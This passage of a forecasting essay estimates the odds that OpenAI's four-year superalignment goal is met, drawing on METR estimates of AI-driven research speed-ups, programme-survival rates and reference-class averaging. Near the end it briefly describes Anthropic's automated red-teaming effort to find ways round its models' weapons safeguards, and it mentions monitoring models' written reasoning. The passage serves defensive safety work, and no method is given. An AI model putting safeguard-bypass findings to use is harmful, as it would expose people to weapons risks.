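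The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

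METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Researchers' work may have sped up much more than progress in the models they build. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. For overall progress to double, software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better software, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first, and stresses that the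 figure is very uncertain.

The table applies these speed-ups to a problem with a 1% chance of being solved each year.

| Speed-up | Source of the figure | Chance if it lasts all four years | Chance if it starts in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Past conjectures | 4% | 4% |
| 1.9 times | METR, progress in capabilities | 7% | 5% |
| 2.9 times | METR, highest estimate | 11% | 7% |
| 10 times | Cotra, researchers' labour | 33% | 18% |
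| 17 times | Needed for even odds over four years | 50% | 27% |

The last column is more realistic for the 2027 deadline, because METR measured the acceleration from October 2025, when more than half of the four years had passed. The tenfold figure is too high unless alignment research depends only on labour. If it depends equally on labour and computing power, as in Cotra's model, ten times the labour produces only about 3.2 (√10) times the progress. The Superalignment team was short of computing power from early on.

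Alignment research may not speed up as much as the rest of AI research. Pachocki writes that current training methods tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. But he also notes that past advances in alignment have been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, researchers could not monitor models' written reasoning until models began to reason in writing.

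The same speed-up also brings more capable systems sooner. Suppose that, without help from AI, alignment would take six more years and superintelligence eight. If AI doubles the pace of both, alignment takes three years and superintelligence four, so alignment comes first and meets a four-year deadline. But if AI doubles only the pace of capabilities progress, superintelligence arrives after four years, with alignment still two years away. A faster pace can therefore help OpenAI meet its date without making the outcome safer. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep up with progress in capabilities.

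Anthropic expects the acceleration to continue. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company declared on 10 November that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress, and it based this on what it expected from future models. If the effect compounds, a rate measured in 2026 will soon be out of date for both alignment and capabilities.

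### The chance that the programme survives

A programme has to last until its deadline as well as solve the problem:

P(goal met) = P(programme survives) × P(solved on time if it survives)

There is no good base rate for the survival of corporate research teams. Seymour Fox recalled that about 60% of curriculum teams eventually finished. Of the five American goals for sending people beyond Earth orbit, only two still had an active programme at the deadline, but most of those deadlines were much further away than four years, which gave governments more time to change their minds. A 60% chance of survival over four years is therefore only a rough assumption, equivalent to a 12% chance of closure each year (0.88^4 ≈ 0.6).

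Only some of the estimates need this correction. The construction and NASA data leave out abandoned projects, so their figures should be multiplied by 60%. The five discovery programmes already count as failures whether or not anyone abandoned them, so multiplying their rate would count the risk of abandonment twice. The rate for conjectures includes solutions by anyone, so it needs a correction only if a solution from outside OpenAI would not count, and OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute.

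| Reference class | Chance within four years | After allowing for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Construction (rail and dams) | 20% | 12% |
| New technology | 5% | 3% |
| Discovery programmes | 5% | 5% |
| Conjectures | 3.9% | 3.9% |

### Combining the classes

A forecaster who is unsure which class fits can average the rates, weighting each class by how likely it is to be the right comparison. Equal weights give (12 + 3 + 5 + 3.9)/4, or 6%. Someone who sees alignment mainly as engineering might put 50% on construction, 30% on new technology and 10% on each of the others, which gives 8%. Someone who thinks a discovery is missing might put 60% on conjectures, 30% on discovery programmes and 10% on new technology, which gives 4%. These two forecasters disagree sharply about the nature of the problem, but their estimates differ by only four percentage points.

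Decisions about what belongs in each class matter more. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the weights equal.

| Change | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Use the 117-year half-life for conjectures | 6% |
| Raise the chance of survival from 60% to 90% | 8% |
| Leave the discovery estimate at 14%, without adjusting for the shorter deadline | 8% |
| Use IT projects instead of rail and dams | 10% |
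| Add two successes to the discovery programmes, also without adjusting | 13% |

The two successes in the last row are the Covid-19 vaccine and the $1,000 genome. Both needed some discovery, and if they are included, Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 33%. Researchers already had promising candidates in both cases, which is a reason to leave them out, but OpenAI also said in 2023 that it had promising ideas. Whether to include IT projects is equally arguable. OpenAI called alignment a machine learning problem, and machine learning is software, but most IT projects do not require inventing a new science.

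### Objections to putting a number on it

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Under the assumptions of Laplace's rule, five failures and no successes leave a 5% chance that the true success rate is above 39%. The 14% is an average over a wide range of possible success rates, and reporting it alone hides that uncertainty.

The cases are not independent either. Three of the five were American medical goals, and the cancer and HIV campaigns both drew on the example of Apollo. If the three medical goals count as one case, there are three failures and the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. Counting them as one raises the estimate because the rule starts from 50% and there are fewer failures to lower it.

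A forecaster can also choose a reference class to suit a conclusion. An optimist, for example, could choose dated goals in AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an automated method of finding ways round its models' safeguards on biological and chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, 87 days early. But Anthropic judged the result itself, already had a technical approach in mind, and could compare the method's findings directly with those of the outsiders. Nobody can make a similar comparison for a superintelligent system, because none exists yet.

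Hindsight can also bias these choices. Anyone making them in late 2026 knows that OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, and may find a 60% chance of survival more plausible than a forecaster would have in 2023. Forecasters can avoid this bias for OpenAI's March 2028 goal by publishing their classes and weights now.
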